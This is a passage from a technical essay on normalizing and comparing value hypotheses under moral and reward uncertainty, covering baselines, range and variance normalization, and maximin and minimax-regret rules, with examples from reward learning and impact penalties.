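Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on d. That is a problem because moral theories bargain only metaphorically, and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst value under each theory, the random dictator point, and a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. They find none of these uniquely compelling and look for results that hold for all of them.

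They can't always avoid the choice. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in a theory that ranks option 1 one unit above option 2, and 1% credence in a theory that ranks option 2 one unit above option 1. Let the zero point, d, be as good as option 1 on the second theory but 100 units worse than option 2 on the first. Their formula then selects option 2, despite the agent's 99% credence in the first theory. On that theory, both options improve on d so much that the difference between them hardly affects the product of gains. Maximin with the same zero also picks option 2, because its worst gain is 1, while option 1's is 0.

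In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge the bargaining approach worse than maximizing expected value with suitably normalized theories. In the published version (2024), they describe this as an open question.

### Offsets in reward learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a zero before their robot could plan against the worst reward function in its sample, and they tested three ways of choosing it. Their reward functions are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass or lava, so fixing a zero means choosing reference features and subtracting the reward for those features under each set of weights.

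The first gives the robot's initial state a value of 0. If the candidate reward functions disagree widely about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is, which the researchers consider desirable.

Another offset uses the average features the robot would have encountered by following Alice's written reward in the training environment. The robot then defaults to behaviour that resembles what Alice had in mind when she wrote the reward. The robot may not be able to match those average features in the new environment. It might then have no option that scores 0 under every reward function, so the status-quo result need not apply.

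The remaining offset compares each trajectory with all the others. For weights w_i, it subtracts

c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i · φ(ξ)) dξ,

where φ(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ. If there are n trajectories and the integral is a sum, c_i lies between the best available reward and that reward plus log n. When differences in reward are large compared with log n, this offset is therefore close to using minimax regret.

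The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test environments resembled the training environment closely enough for the robot to find a similar path around the lava. They expect the best offset to vary from case to case.

In apprenticeship learning, where a program learns from an expert's behaviour, the expert is an obvious baseline. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w that are non-negative and add up to 1. Write μ(ψ) for the expected discounted feature totals of a policy ψ, which may be a random mixture of simpler policies, and μ_E for the expert's. Their algorithm approximates the policy that achieves

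v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

This is maximin with the expert's utility set to zero. For a given policy, some worst-case weight vector w puts all its weight on one feature, so there is effectively one hypothesis per feature.

The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert's, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem v* stays the same if the weights are chosen first and the policy second. If a policy exceeds the expert's total on every feature, v* is positive and the program can outperform the expert. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng is designed to match the expert's feature totals, so the program performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert performs badly.

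When no expert is available, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to 0. This barely changes the algorithm, but the baseline becomes an imaginary policy with a total of zero on every feature. Adding a constant to a feature everywhere can then change the policy, whereas with an expert it has no effect because it raises μ(ψ) and μ_E equally.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that, with an expert baseline, uncertainty about a feature's weight cancels out if the program encounters that feature as often as the expert does. For example, disagreement about lava's weight adds nothing to the risk of a program that steps on lava exactly as often as the expert.

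### Objections to baselines

The status-quo result applies in full only to a Pareto-optimal baseline. An agent with many hypotheses can therefore reduce the risk of never acting by using a baseline that leaves room for improvement, such as the behaviour of a competent but imperfect expert. It can also drop hypotheses that nobody takes seriously. If it still can't find an improvement, it can ask for feedback. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) similarly suggests that when a system is penalised for changing its environment, a high penalty could prompt it to ask its designer for feedback rather than only deter the action.

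Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. Maximin would still avoid the crash if it were the baseline, because many options are better under every hypothesis. But such a baseline provides little protection, and it can distort the comparison if the crash is much worse under some hypotheses than others. Experts could instead design a safe policy as the baseline, though Lindner and colleagues say this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

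A related complaint is that a status-quo baseline favours the present even when the present is bad. D scores only 1 out of 10 under U, yet no gain under U can justify leaving it if the move is at all worse under V. One can reply that this baseline puts the burden of proof on change without implying that the present is good, and that maximin will still leave the status quo if some alternative is better on every view. This defence is reasonable when mistakes are irreversible, but much weaker if the present already reflects V and neglects U, since the rule then protects whichever hypothesis happened to be acted on first. An agent worried about this could use the random dictator point or minimax regret.

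"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the agent's starting state, the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted, and the state that would exist if it had skipped only its last action. In one of the paper's test cases, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless a robot removes it.

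Suppose a vase will break unless a robot removes it. An intact vase is worth 10 under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second, while the effort of removing it counts as a loss of 1 under the second only. Zero could be set at the status quo, which could reasonably mean either what happens if the robot never acts or the starting state, with the vase intact and no effort spent. If zero is what happens when the robot never acts, removing the vase scores 10 and −1 and leaving it scores 0 under both hypotheses, so maximin leaves it to break. If zero is the starting state, removing the vase scores 0 and −1 and leaving it scores −10 and 0, so maximin removes it.

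Each choice of baseline causes its own problems for systems that penalize any difference from it. Using the starting state can make a robot interfere with changes it didn't cause. Using a world in which the robot never acted can make it collect a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that such a system may try to reverse its earlier actions even if the reversal is harmful. Using a world in which the robot skipped only its last action removes this incentive, but Lindner and colleagues object that it also removes the incentive to make useful corrections, such as closing a front door that the robot opened on its way out.

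Some of these problems don't carry over to maximin, which uses the baseline only to set a zero. Putting the vase back earns nothing for resembling the baseline, and it loses 10 under the hypothesis that the vase is valuable. The baseline is still ambiguous, so the designer has to specify one complete course of events.

Finally, a baseline can create an incentive to make things worse. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* uses an axiom requiring a player's payoff to rise with their disagreement payoff. This is a natural feature of bargaining, but it lets players gain by manipulating the disagreement point. Suppose someone who favours V damages the default S so that it scores 2 under U instead of 4. B's gains become 5 and 2, C's become 3 and 4, and maximin switches from B to C, which V ranks higher. An agent rewarded for its guaranteed gain over the default has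 a similar incentive. If it can reduce S to 0 under both hypotheses, B's guaranteed gain rises from 2 to 6, although B is no better than before.

The designer can prevent this by fixing the baseline before the agent, or anyone with a stake in the outcome, can influence it. However, a fixed baseline can become outdated. If S later becomes impossible, the agent will still compare its options with S, but it will no longer be guaranteed an option that scores at least 0.

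## Stretching every hypothesis to the same range

A baseline fixes the zero of each scale but leaves the unit open. Range normalization fixes both, by giving every hypothesis the same lowest score and the same highest score. The agent finds the worst value m_i and the best value M_i of each hypothesis over its options, and replaces u_i(x) with

n_i(x) = (u_i(x) − m_i) / (M_i − m_i).

Under every hypothesis, the worst option now scores 0 and the best scores 1. Replacing u_i with a·u_i + b leaves the normalized scores unchanged, because b cancels in both differences and a cancels in the ratio.

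In the five-option example, U and V both run from 0 to 10, so the formula divides their scores by 10. B scores 0.7 under U and 0.6 under V, and its worst score of 0.6 is higher than the worst score of any other option. Adding 10 to V or doubling it before rescaling would no longer change the result.

Within each hypothesis, the normalized scores can be read as lottery probabilities. B's score of 0.6 means that, under V, B is exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of E, the best option, and a 40% chance of A, the worst. Comparing scores between hypotheses requires the extra assumption that all their worst options are equally bad and all their best options are equally good.

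The formula divides by zero when a hypothesis is indifferent, meaning that it values all the options equally. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, leave such a function as it is, since its scale makes no difference to expected value. It does make a difference to maximin. The earlier hypothesis that gave every option −100 made them all tie, and one that gives every option 0.5 would make B tie with C. The agent can avoid this by giving every option a score of 1 under an indifferent hypothesis, which then never lowers an option's worst score. Minimax regret needs no such convention, because no option has any regret under an indifferent hypothesis.

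### From people to moral theories

Welfare economists call this method the zero-one rule and use it to compare utilities between people. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, utilities scaled this way have appeared in the literature many times and been criticized almost as often. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility only represents strength of preference, this is the only way to compare people's utilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject his claim because one can equalize other statistics of a utility function instead of its range.

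Normalized utilities are also standard in computational social choice, which studies algorithms for voting and dividing resources. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for normalizing. One is that without normalization, a method that maximizes the lowest utility will mostly serve whoever has the smallest numbers. Another is that normalization prevents people from gaining influence just by scaling their reported utilities up or down. Both reasons apply to a maximin agent whose reward functions come from several designers.

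Ted Lockhart brought the rule into the study of moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), calling it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In any situation, the principle assigns the same degree of rightness to each theory's best available action, and the same lower degree to each theory's worst. Lockhart makes an exception for a theory that ranks all the actions equally, and treats them all as maximally right, which is the convention maximin needs. He wanted to maximize expected rightness, which requires only a common unit, but his principle also provides a common zero.

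### Why maximin and minimax regret now agree

As shown earlier, minimax regret is maximin applied after shifting each hypothesis's best value to 0. If the best feasible value is already the same number M under every hypothesis, this shift is the same for all of them, and

max over i of R_i(x) = M − min over i of u_i(x).

The two rules therefore rank the options in the same order. Range normalization sets M to 1, so B's worst score of 0.6 corresponds to a worst regret of 0.4.

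The proof uses only the best values, so the worst values could differ. It also covers lotteries, since no lottery is better under a hypothesis than the best option under that hypothesis. The proof fails if the agent measures the ranges over options it can't choose, because the best feasible option might then score 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under another.

An agent that accepts range normalization therefore doesn't have to choose between the two rules. A hypothesis also can't determine the maximin choice just by giving every option a very low score, because every hypothesis now gives at least one option a score of 1.

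### Relative egalitarianism and relative utilitarianism

Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, applies leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst score, to people's 0–1 utilities. He calls the result relative egalitarianism and shows that it is the only method of ranking lotteries that satisfies five axioms. Restated for value hypotheses, they are:

- Pareto: if every hypothesis ranks x at least as high as y, so does the agent, and if some hypothesis also ranks x strictly higher, so does the agent.
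- Anonymity: it makes no difference which hypothesis holds which preferences.
- Separability: a hypothesis that is indifferent between x and y has no influence on how the agent ranks them.
- Preference for compromise: suppose some hypotheses prefer x to y and all the others prefer y to x. If each of them ranks z strictly above its less preferred option of the two and no higher than its preferred one, the agent must not rank z below both x and y.
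- Independence of inessential expansions: new options don't change the ranking of the old ones, as long as no hypothesis considers a new option better than its previous best or worse than its previous worst.

Roughly, the first four axioms require the agent to use leximin on some set of numbers, and the fifth requires those numbers to be the 0–1 scores. Separability only settles ties. Without it, the other axioms still imply that an option with a higher worst score ranks above one whose worst score is lower, which is all a maximin agent needs.

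The argument depends on two unusual axioms. Preference for compromise is very strong, as Sprumont acknowledges. An option that scores 1 out of 10 under both U and V would count as a compromise between A and E, and relative egalitarianism would rank it above both, although choosing it over A gives up nine tenths of U's range to gain one tenth of V's. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for the independence axiom and defends it mainly as convenient. He also calls its focus on best and worst outcomes "somewhat ad hoc". That focus produces the 0–1 scale, so the axioms don't provide an independent reason to choose the range over other statistics.

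Sprumont wants to be fair to people, who may each deserve a chance of getting what they want, a reason that doesn't apply to hypotheses. A closer precedent is Klaus Nehring's 2000 work on a single decision-maker who is completely ignorant of the facts. As Sprumont describes it, Nehring treats each extreme belief about the facts as a fictitious person and selects an undominated lottery that gives all of them the same utility on a 0–1 scale. In the five-option example, the corresponding lottery has a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of C, and scores 0.65 under both hypotheses. This lottery is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if the disagreement point gives each hypothesis its worst value.

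Relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens derived from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, adds up the same scores instead of taking the lowest. It satisfies all of Sprumont's axioms except preference for compromise. In the example, B, C and every lottery between them score 1.3, while A, D and E score 1 and the poor compromise scores 0.2. If two hypotheses rank two options in opposite orders, relative utilitarianism ranks a coin flip between the options equal to either one, whereas relative egalitarianism ranks the coin flip higher.

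Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, give a more transparent derivation. They start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the preferences of individuals and society all satisfy expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add the requirement that society should be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

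Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference by converting each lottery into an equally good gamble between the person's best and worst outcomes. The strength of a preference is the difference between the two gambles' chances of the best outcome. Under V, for example, the preference for C over B has a strength of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With this measure, everyone's 0–1 utilities must receive the same weight. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the measure to compare people is a normative judgment, and that it treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not. Likewise, an agent that normalizes its hypotheses treats them as having equal amounts at stake.

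### A guarantee under every weighting

B's worst score of 0.6 also provides a guarantee for an agent that would rather maximize a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* compares an option's weighted sum with the highest weighted sum that any option achieves with the same weights. It defines the option's performance index as the smallest ratio of the first sum to the second across all possible sets of weights.

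The paper proves that the index equals the smallest of the ratios u_i(x)/M_i, one for each criterion, so there is no need to check infinitely many weightings. As explained earlier, no weighting can produce a ratio below that number, and putting all the weight on the criterion with the smallest ratio produces exactly that number.

If the agent first subtracts each criterion's lowest feasible value, as the paper suggests, the ratios equal the range-normalized scores. B therefore achieves at least 60% of the optimum under every weighting of U and V. The corresponding minimums are 50% for C, 10% for D, and 0% for A and E. B's ratio falls to 60% only when V has all the weight. With equal weights, B and C tie for the highest sum.

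These weights can represent both the agent's credences and the exchange rate between the hypotheses. An agent that wants to maximize expected value but knows neither can therefore still guarantee itself 60% of the best expected value available, provided it measures value under each hypothesis from that hypothesis's worst option. Like relative regret, this percentage depends on where zero is set. Adding 90 to every score in the original table would raise B's guarantee to 96% without making B any better.

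Partial knowledge of the weights improves the guarantee. If the agent knows that the weight on U is between 40% and 60%, the paper shows that only those two extremes need checking. At 40%, C is best with a weighted sum of 6.8, and B has 6.4. At 60%, B is best. B's guarantee is therefore about 94%, only slightly above C's.

Two options can tie on the index even if one is plainly better. For example, an option that scored 6 under both U and V would tie with B at 0.6, although B is better under U and equally good under V. The paper accepts only Pareto-optimal options, which eliminates the new one. It recommends adding a small multiple of the average ratio to the index so that a computer finds a Pareto-optimal option directly. Leximin also ranks B above the new option.

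### Whether the range is an arbitrary choice

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary in equalizing the maximum and minimum rather than the mean and the maximum. Amartya Sen had earlier made a similar point about people's utilities, arguing that one could just as fairly set each person's worst alternative to 0 and scale the rest so that the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1.

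These alternatives matter in the five-option example. Each cell in the B and C columns gives the score under U and then under V.

| What the scale equalizes | B | C | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst at 0, best at 1 | 0.70; 0.60 | 0.50; 0.80 | B | B |
| Worst at 0, sum of 1 (Sen) | 0.30; 0.18 | 0.22; 0.24 | C | B |
| Mean at 0, best at 1 (Sepielli) | 0.44; −0.18 | 0.07; 0.41 | C | C |

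V rates most of the options highly, so Sen's scale shrinks V's scores more than U's, which gives V more influence over maximin's result. Maximin and minimax regret select different options on his scale because the hypotheses no longer have the same maximum.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that we can rule out both alternatives. Suppose one theory gives nine options a score of 10 and a tenth option 0, while another gives the nine options 0 and the tenth 10. We have no reason to give either theory a larger unit, and range normalization gives them equal units. But equalizing the distance between the mean and the best score makes the first theory's unit nine times as large, because that distance is 1 point on the first theory and 9 points on the second. Equalizing the distance between the mean and the worst score makes the second theory's unit nine times as large.

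This reply works against the two alternatives, but it doesn't favor the range over other measures of spread, such as the variance, which pass the same test. The agreement between maximin and minimax regret doesn't single out the range either, because Sepielli's scale also gives every hypothesis the same maximum. The lack of a reason to prefer range normalization is a serious problem if the scale is supposed to reveal how the hypotheses really compare. But if there is no fact about how they compare and the agent only needs an even-handed way to act, a partly arbitrary convention may be acceptable.

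### Unequal stakes and absolute prohibitions

Another objection is that a decision may matter much more under one theory than under another. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, finds it implausible to treat the two theories equally in such cases. For example, a small lie might be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian.

Suppose the five-option example also includes a hypothesis W, which scores B at 99 and the other options at 100. After normalization, B scores 0 under W and the others score 1. Maximin now picks C, and would do so however small the gap. If there were no gap, W would count as indifferent and maximin would pick B again.

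One can reply that a gap of 1 is small only in comparison with something else, since we could write the same scores as 0 and 1,000. If the agent has a common unit in which W's gap is trivial, it should use that unit instead of normalizing. If W assigns much larger differences to options in other decisions, the agent could measure W's range over those options too. Without either kind of evidence, there is no basis for calling the gap small.

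Measuring the range more widely causes a different problem, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate with the example of Sophie. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. Her remaining 1% is in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

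If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best possible outcome to the worst is on utilitarianism. Suppose Sophie's family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Saving them is then worth only about two ten-billionths of the utilitarian range. To maximize expected value, Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

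Part of what makes this verdict incredible is that a tiny credence prevails over a huge one. If the agent uses a worst-case rule, this isn't an objection to range normalization in particular, because such rules ignore credences on any scale. But maximin still selects telling the truth, because lying scores 0 on the absolutist theory, while telling the truth scores 1 there and above 0 on utilitarianism. Minimax regret also selects telling the truth, which has a maximum regret of two ten-billionths, compared with 1 for lying. Both rules would give the same answer even if Sophie were 99.99% sure of utilitarianism.

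Lockhart's own version measures the range only over the options in the current situation, and it gives a tie. Lying scores 0 on absolutism and 1 on utilitarianism, while telling the truth scores 1 and 0. Now suppose Sophie can also stay silent, which absolutism permits and which gives her family some chance of survival. If silence scores 1 on absolutism and 0.3 on utilitarianism, maximin and minimax regret both select it.

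More generally, a hypothesis that divides options only into permitted and forbidden acts as a veto under range normalization. Every forbidden option scores 0, so maximin rejects it whenever some permitted option is above the minimum under all the other hypotheses. A designer may want this if the hypothesis is that a robot must never harm anyone, but it is much less attractive if the prohibition is a remote possibility. An agent that ignores credences when it chooses can still use them beforehand to decide which hypotheses to consider. If every option is forbidden by at least one of the remaining hypotheses, all options have a worst score of 0 and maximin gives no guidance. Leximin then favours the options that score 0 under the fewest hypotheses.

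### A hypothesis and its negation

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arrived at the same scale from reinforcement learning. Because ordinary regret depends on the unit and relative regret on the zero, Turner defines a policy's proportional regret as

(best return − the policy's return) / (best return − worst return),

and sets it to 0 if all policies have the same return. This is 1 minus the range-normalized score, so minimizing the largest proportional regret is maximin on normalized scores.

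Turner proves that this rule guarantees little if the agent is too uncertain. Suppose the hypotheses include a function u that isn't constant across the options, along with its negation −u or any positive rescaling and shift of −u. Negation swaps the best and worst options, so an option with a normalized score of s under u scores 1 − s under −u. One of these scores is always at most 0.5, so no option or lottery can have a worst normalized score above 0.5.

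If we add −U to the five-option example, the options score 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 under it. B's worst score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and maximin picks C, which reaches the limit of 0.5. With range normalization, a hypothesis and its negation pull the agent towards the midpoint between the best and worst options, whereas they keep it where it is with a Pareto-optimal baseline, as described earlier.

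This can happen even if the agent doesn't consider −u a serious hypothesis. Suppose it knows only that the reward in each state is between 0 and 1. For every reward function r that fits this description, 1 − r also fits and ranks all policies in the opposite order. Turner shows that the one-half limit then applies whenever the agent has a meaningful choice.

The limit assumes that the agent can't find out which reward function is true. Suppose instead that a supervisor can switch the agent to the best policy for the true reward function after t steps, and that until then the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that the agent's largest proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and 10 steps each for t and k, the agent loses at most about 18% of the range, even if any reward function might be the true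 one. Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic. The bound also doesn't apply to an agent that has to make an irreversible choice before the supervisor can step in.

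## Equalizing variance or another measure of spread

Range normalization depends only on the best and worst options under each hypothesis, and ignores how the other options are distributed between them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare it with five alternatives, each of which equalizes a different measure of how far apart a hypothesis's scores are:

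- Variance normalization equalizes the average squared distance between an option's score and the mean score. This also equalizes the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.
- Median-deviation normalization equalizes the average distance between an option's score and the median score.
- Mean-difference normalization equalizes the average distance between the scores of two options.
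- Max-mean normalization, Sepielli's alternative to the range, equalizes the gap between the best score and the mean.
- Mean-min normalization, which is equivalent to Sen's alternative, equalizes the gap between the mean and the worst score.

They tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of these methods. They assume that the agent maximizes expected value, so we need to check how much of their argument applies to maximin and minimax regret.

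### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors judge the methods by a "principle of equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. Matching average and total utilitarianism at a population of one, for example, would violate this principle, because total utilitarianism would then determine almost every real choice about population, even for an agent with far more credence in average utilitarianism.

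MacAskill and colleagues apply the principle only to theories that can't be compared, because among comparable theories, one on which less is at stake should have less influence.

A method that gives theories equal say should work for theories that distribute value across options in very different ways. On a top-heavy theory, most options are close to the best and a few are terrible, and a bottom-heavy theory is the reverse. A bipolar theory sorts options into two clusters, such as permitted and forbidden. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good or bad.

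Suppose each theory scores ten options from 0 to 10. The top-heavy theory scores nine options at 10 and one at 0, while the bottom-heavy theory scores one at 10 and nine at 0. These are the pair used earlier against Sepielli's and Sen's alternatives. The bipolar theory scores five options at 10 and five at 0, and the outlier theory scores one at 10, one at 0 and the rest at 5. The table shows the gap between each theory's best and worst options after normalization.

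| What the method equalizes | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Median deviation | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean difference | 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Max-mean | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

As before, only the last two methods treat these mirror-image theories differently. Range normalization gives the bipolar and outlier theories the same range. This gives the bipolar theory much more influence, because 25 of the 45 pairs of options are a full range apart on that theory, compared with only one on the outlier theory. The absolutist theory that stopped Sophie from lying to the murderer had the same advantage over bounded utilitarianism. The other three methods reduce this advantage, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors find that intuitions about such cases don't settle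 which of the three is best.

### Distance from an indifferent theory

Their first formal argument starts from the fact that an indifferent theory, one that assigns every option the same value, has no effect on which option has the highest expected value. They therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory.

With n options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories form the line on which all coordinates are equal. For U, with scores of 10, 7, 5, 1 and 0, the closest point on that line gives every option U's mean score, 4.6. The distance is

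√(5.4² + 2.4² + 0.4² + 3.6² + 4.6²) ≈ 8.3,

which is √5 times U's standard deviation. In general the distance is √n times the standard deviation, and n is the same for every theory, so theories are equally far from indifference when their standard deviations are equal.

This result depends on using Euclidean distance. If we add up the absolute differences instead, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the median score, and equal distance requires median-deviation normalization. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the score halfway between the best and worst. The distance is then half the range, so equal distance requires range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors point out that Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right choice.

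### Voting power

The second argument uses an idea from voting theory. A voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the outcome, if all combinations of other votes are equally likely. By analogy, suppose we know nothing about how an agent divides its credence among theories. The power of theory T is then the probability that giving T a tiny extra credence p changes the agent's choice.

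If T ranks A above B, the extra credence raises A relative to B by about p × (T(A) − T(B)). This reverses their order only if A was behind by less than that amount. When p is small, the probability of this is proportional to T(A) − T(B). The sum of these probabilities over all pairs of options is proportional to the mean difference, so equal voting power requires mean-difference normalization.

But some reversals matter more than others. According to T, choosing A instead of B is an improvement of T(A) − T(B). The probability of each reversal times the improvement is proportional to (T(A) − T(B))², and the average of these squares is proportional to the variance. So giving theories equal voting power in this sense requires equalizing their variances, as long as the agent uses the same units to make its choice and to measure the improvement. The proof also assumes that, before we know anything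 about the agent's theories, all options are equally likely to rank first.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors find it more natural to take the size of the improvement into account. They prefer variance normalization because it is the only method that both arguments can support when size is considered.

### Maximin also needs a zero

Variance normalization fixes only the unit, which is all that expected value requires. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors mention that setting every mean to 0 could also be convenient. This turns the scores into z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities measured on different scales. However, setting the means to 0 can change the choice under maximin.

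In the five-option example, U has a mean of 4.6 and a population standard deviation (dividing by 5 rather than 4) of 3.72, and V has a mean of 6.6 and a population standard deviation of 3.56. The last column keeps the same units but sets each hypothesis's worst option to 0.

| Option | z-score under U | z-score under V | Worst z-score | Worst score with each worst option at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
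| A | 1.45 | −1.86 | −1.86 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.69 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| D | −0.97 | 0.68 | −0.97 | 0.27 |
| E | −1.24 | 0.96 | −1.24 | 0 |

Maximin picks C with z-scores and B with the other zero. Both scales use the same unit, so the zero alone causes the switch. If the agent can use lotteries, maximin gives B a 26% chance with z-scores and an 82% chance with the other zero, and C gets the rest.

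Only C is above average under both hypotheses, so if each mean is 0, maximin picks C whatever the units are. The next table shows what happens with the other measures of spread.

| What the method equalizes | Value for U | Value for V | Maximin, mean at 0 | Maximin, worst option at 0 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | C | B | B |
| Standard deviation | 3.72 | 3.56 | C | B | B |
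| Median deviation | 3.2 | 2.6 | C | B | B |
| Mean difference | 5.2 | 4.6 | C | B | B |
| Max-mean | 5.4 | 3.4 | C | B | C |
| Mean-min | 4.6 | 6.6 | C | C | B |

The first four methods, which treat mirror-image theories alike, lead to the same choices here. Median deviation comes closest to changing a choice. It makes a unit of V worth 1.23 units of U, and the minimax regret choice would switch to C at 1.25.

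The geometric argument gives no reason to adopt any particular zero, because it gives indifferent theories no influence, whatever single score they assign to all the options. One could still set the zero by subtracting the nearest indifferent theory, which means using the mean for variance, the median for median deviation, and the midpoint for the range. In the example, the first two zeros lead to C and the third to B.

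### Influence under a worst-case rule

The assumption that indifferent theories have no influence is false for maximin, because a theory can become almost indifferent without losing any influence over the choice. Suppose we set both means to 0 and shrink V's scores until they are all very close to 0. Under expected value, V would stop mattering and the agent would choose A, the best option according to U. Under maximin, the agent would still choose C. A, B and C all have positive scores under U, so their worst scores are now their tiny scores under V, and only C's is positive.

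The assumption works better for minimax regret, because a nearly indifferent hypothesis produces almost no regret. If we shrink V in the same way, minimax regret picks A. Still, a hypothesis influences this rule only through the options for which it produces the largest regret, whereas every difference counts in a sum. The voting-power argument is harder to adapt to either rule, because it measures the effect of extra credence, and neither rule uses credences.

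Variance normalization does have one advantage for minimax regret. Range normalization turns an absolute prohibition into a veto, but with equal variances, a large enough gain under another hypothesis can outweigh it. If a hypothesis forbids a share q of the options and otherwise ranks them equally, the gap between permitted and forbidden options is

1/√(q(1 − q))

standard deviations. This is 2 if the hypothesis forbids half of the options, and about 10 if it forbids 1% of them. Rarer prohibitions are therefore harder to outweigh. That may suit a designer who wants a robot to avoid a few catastrophic actions, but it also strengthens a taboo that few people take seriously.

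### Armstrong's case for max-mean

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, finds max-mean the most appealing. The mean is the expected value of a policy chosen at random and the maximum is the value of the best policy, so the gap between them is how much an agent with that utility function can gain by choosing well. The worst policy has no comparable significance, and Armstrong suspects that letting it affect the scale invites extortion.

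The gap also measures the value of information. If an agent that knows nothing about its utility function can do no better than a random policy, the gap is the most utility it would give up to learn that function.

For minimax regret, the gap is the average regret of the options. Max-mean normalization sets this average to 1 under every hypothesis, so a regret above 1 means an option is worse than picking at random. In the example, B has a regret of 1.18 under V, while C's regrets are 0.93 and 0.59. Minimax regret selects C because it is the only option that is better than picking at random under both hypotheses.

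The main objection to max-mean is that it treats top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories unequally. It puts the top-heavy theory's one terrible option 10 units below the others, but the bottom-heavy theory's one excellent option only 1.1 units above the rest. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors see no reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs. An agent that uses a worst-case rule might have one, since it is trying to avoid disasters.

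Armstrong also worries that variance and mean difference are sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent faces a decision that matters only under U or one that matters only under V. Each decision has a standard deviation of 1 under the relevant hypothesis. A policy specifies what to do in both cases, and each case has probability one half, so the standard deviation across policies is 0.5 under both hypotheses.

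Now suppose that before the V decision the agent will see a star that is equally likely to look reddish or bluish. Policies can then prescribe a different action for each colour. Good and bad actions partly cancel out within a policy, so V's standard deviation falls to about 0.35. Variance normalization therefore makes V's differences about 40% larger relative to U's, although the star's colour matters under neither hypothesis. Max-mean, mean-min and range normalization are unaffected. Armstrong prefers max-mean but concludes that range normalization has the best formal properties, partly because it is also the only one of these methods unaffected by duplicated options.

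### Variance voting in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted variance normalization to agents that make a sequence of decisions. Their agent has a credence C_i in each moral theory i and learns Q_i(s, a), the theory's expected total choiceworthiness if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its compromise policy. In each state, it chooses the action that maximizes

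sum over i of C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i,

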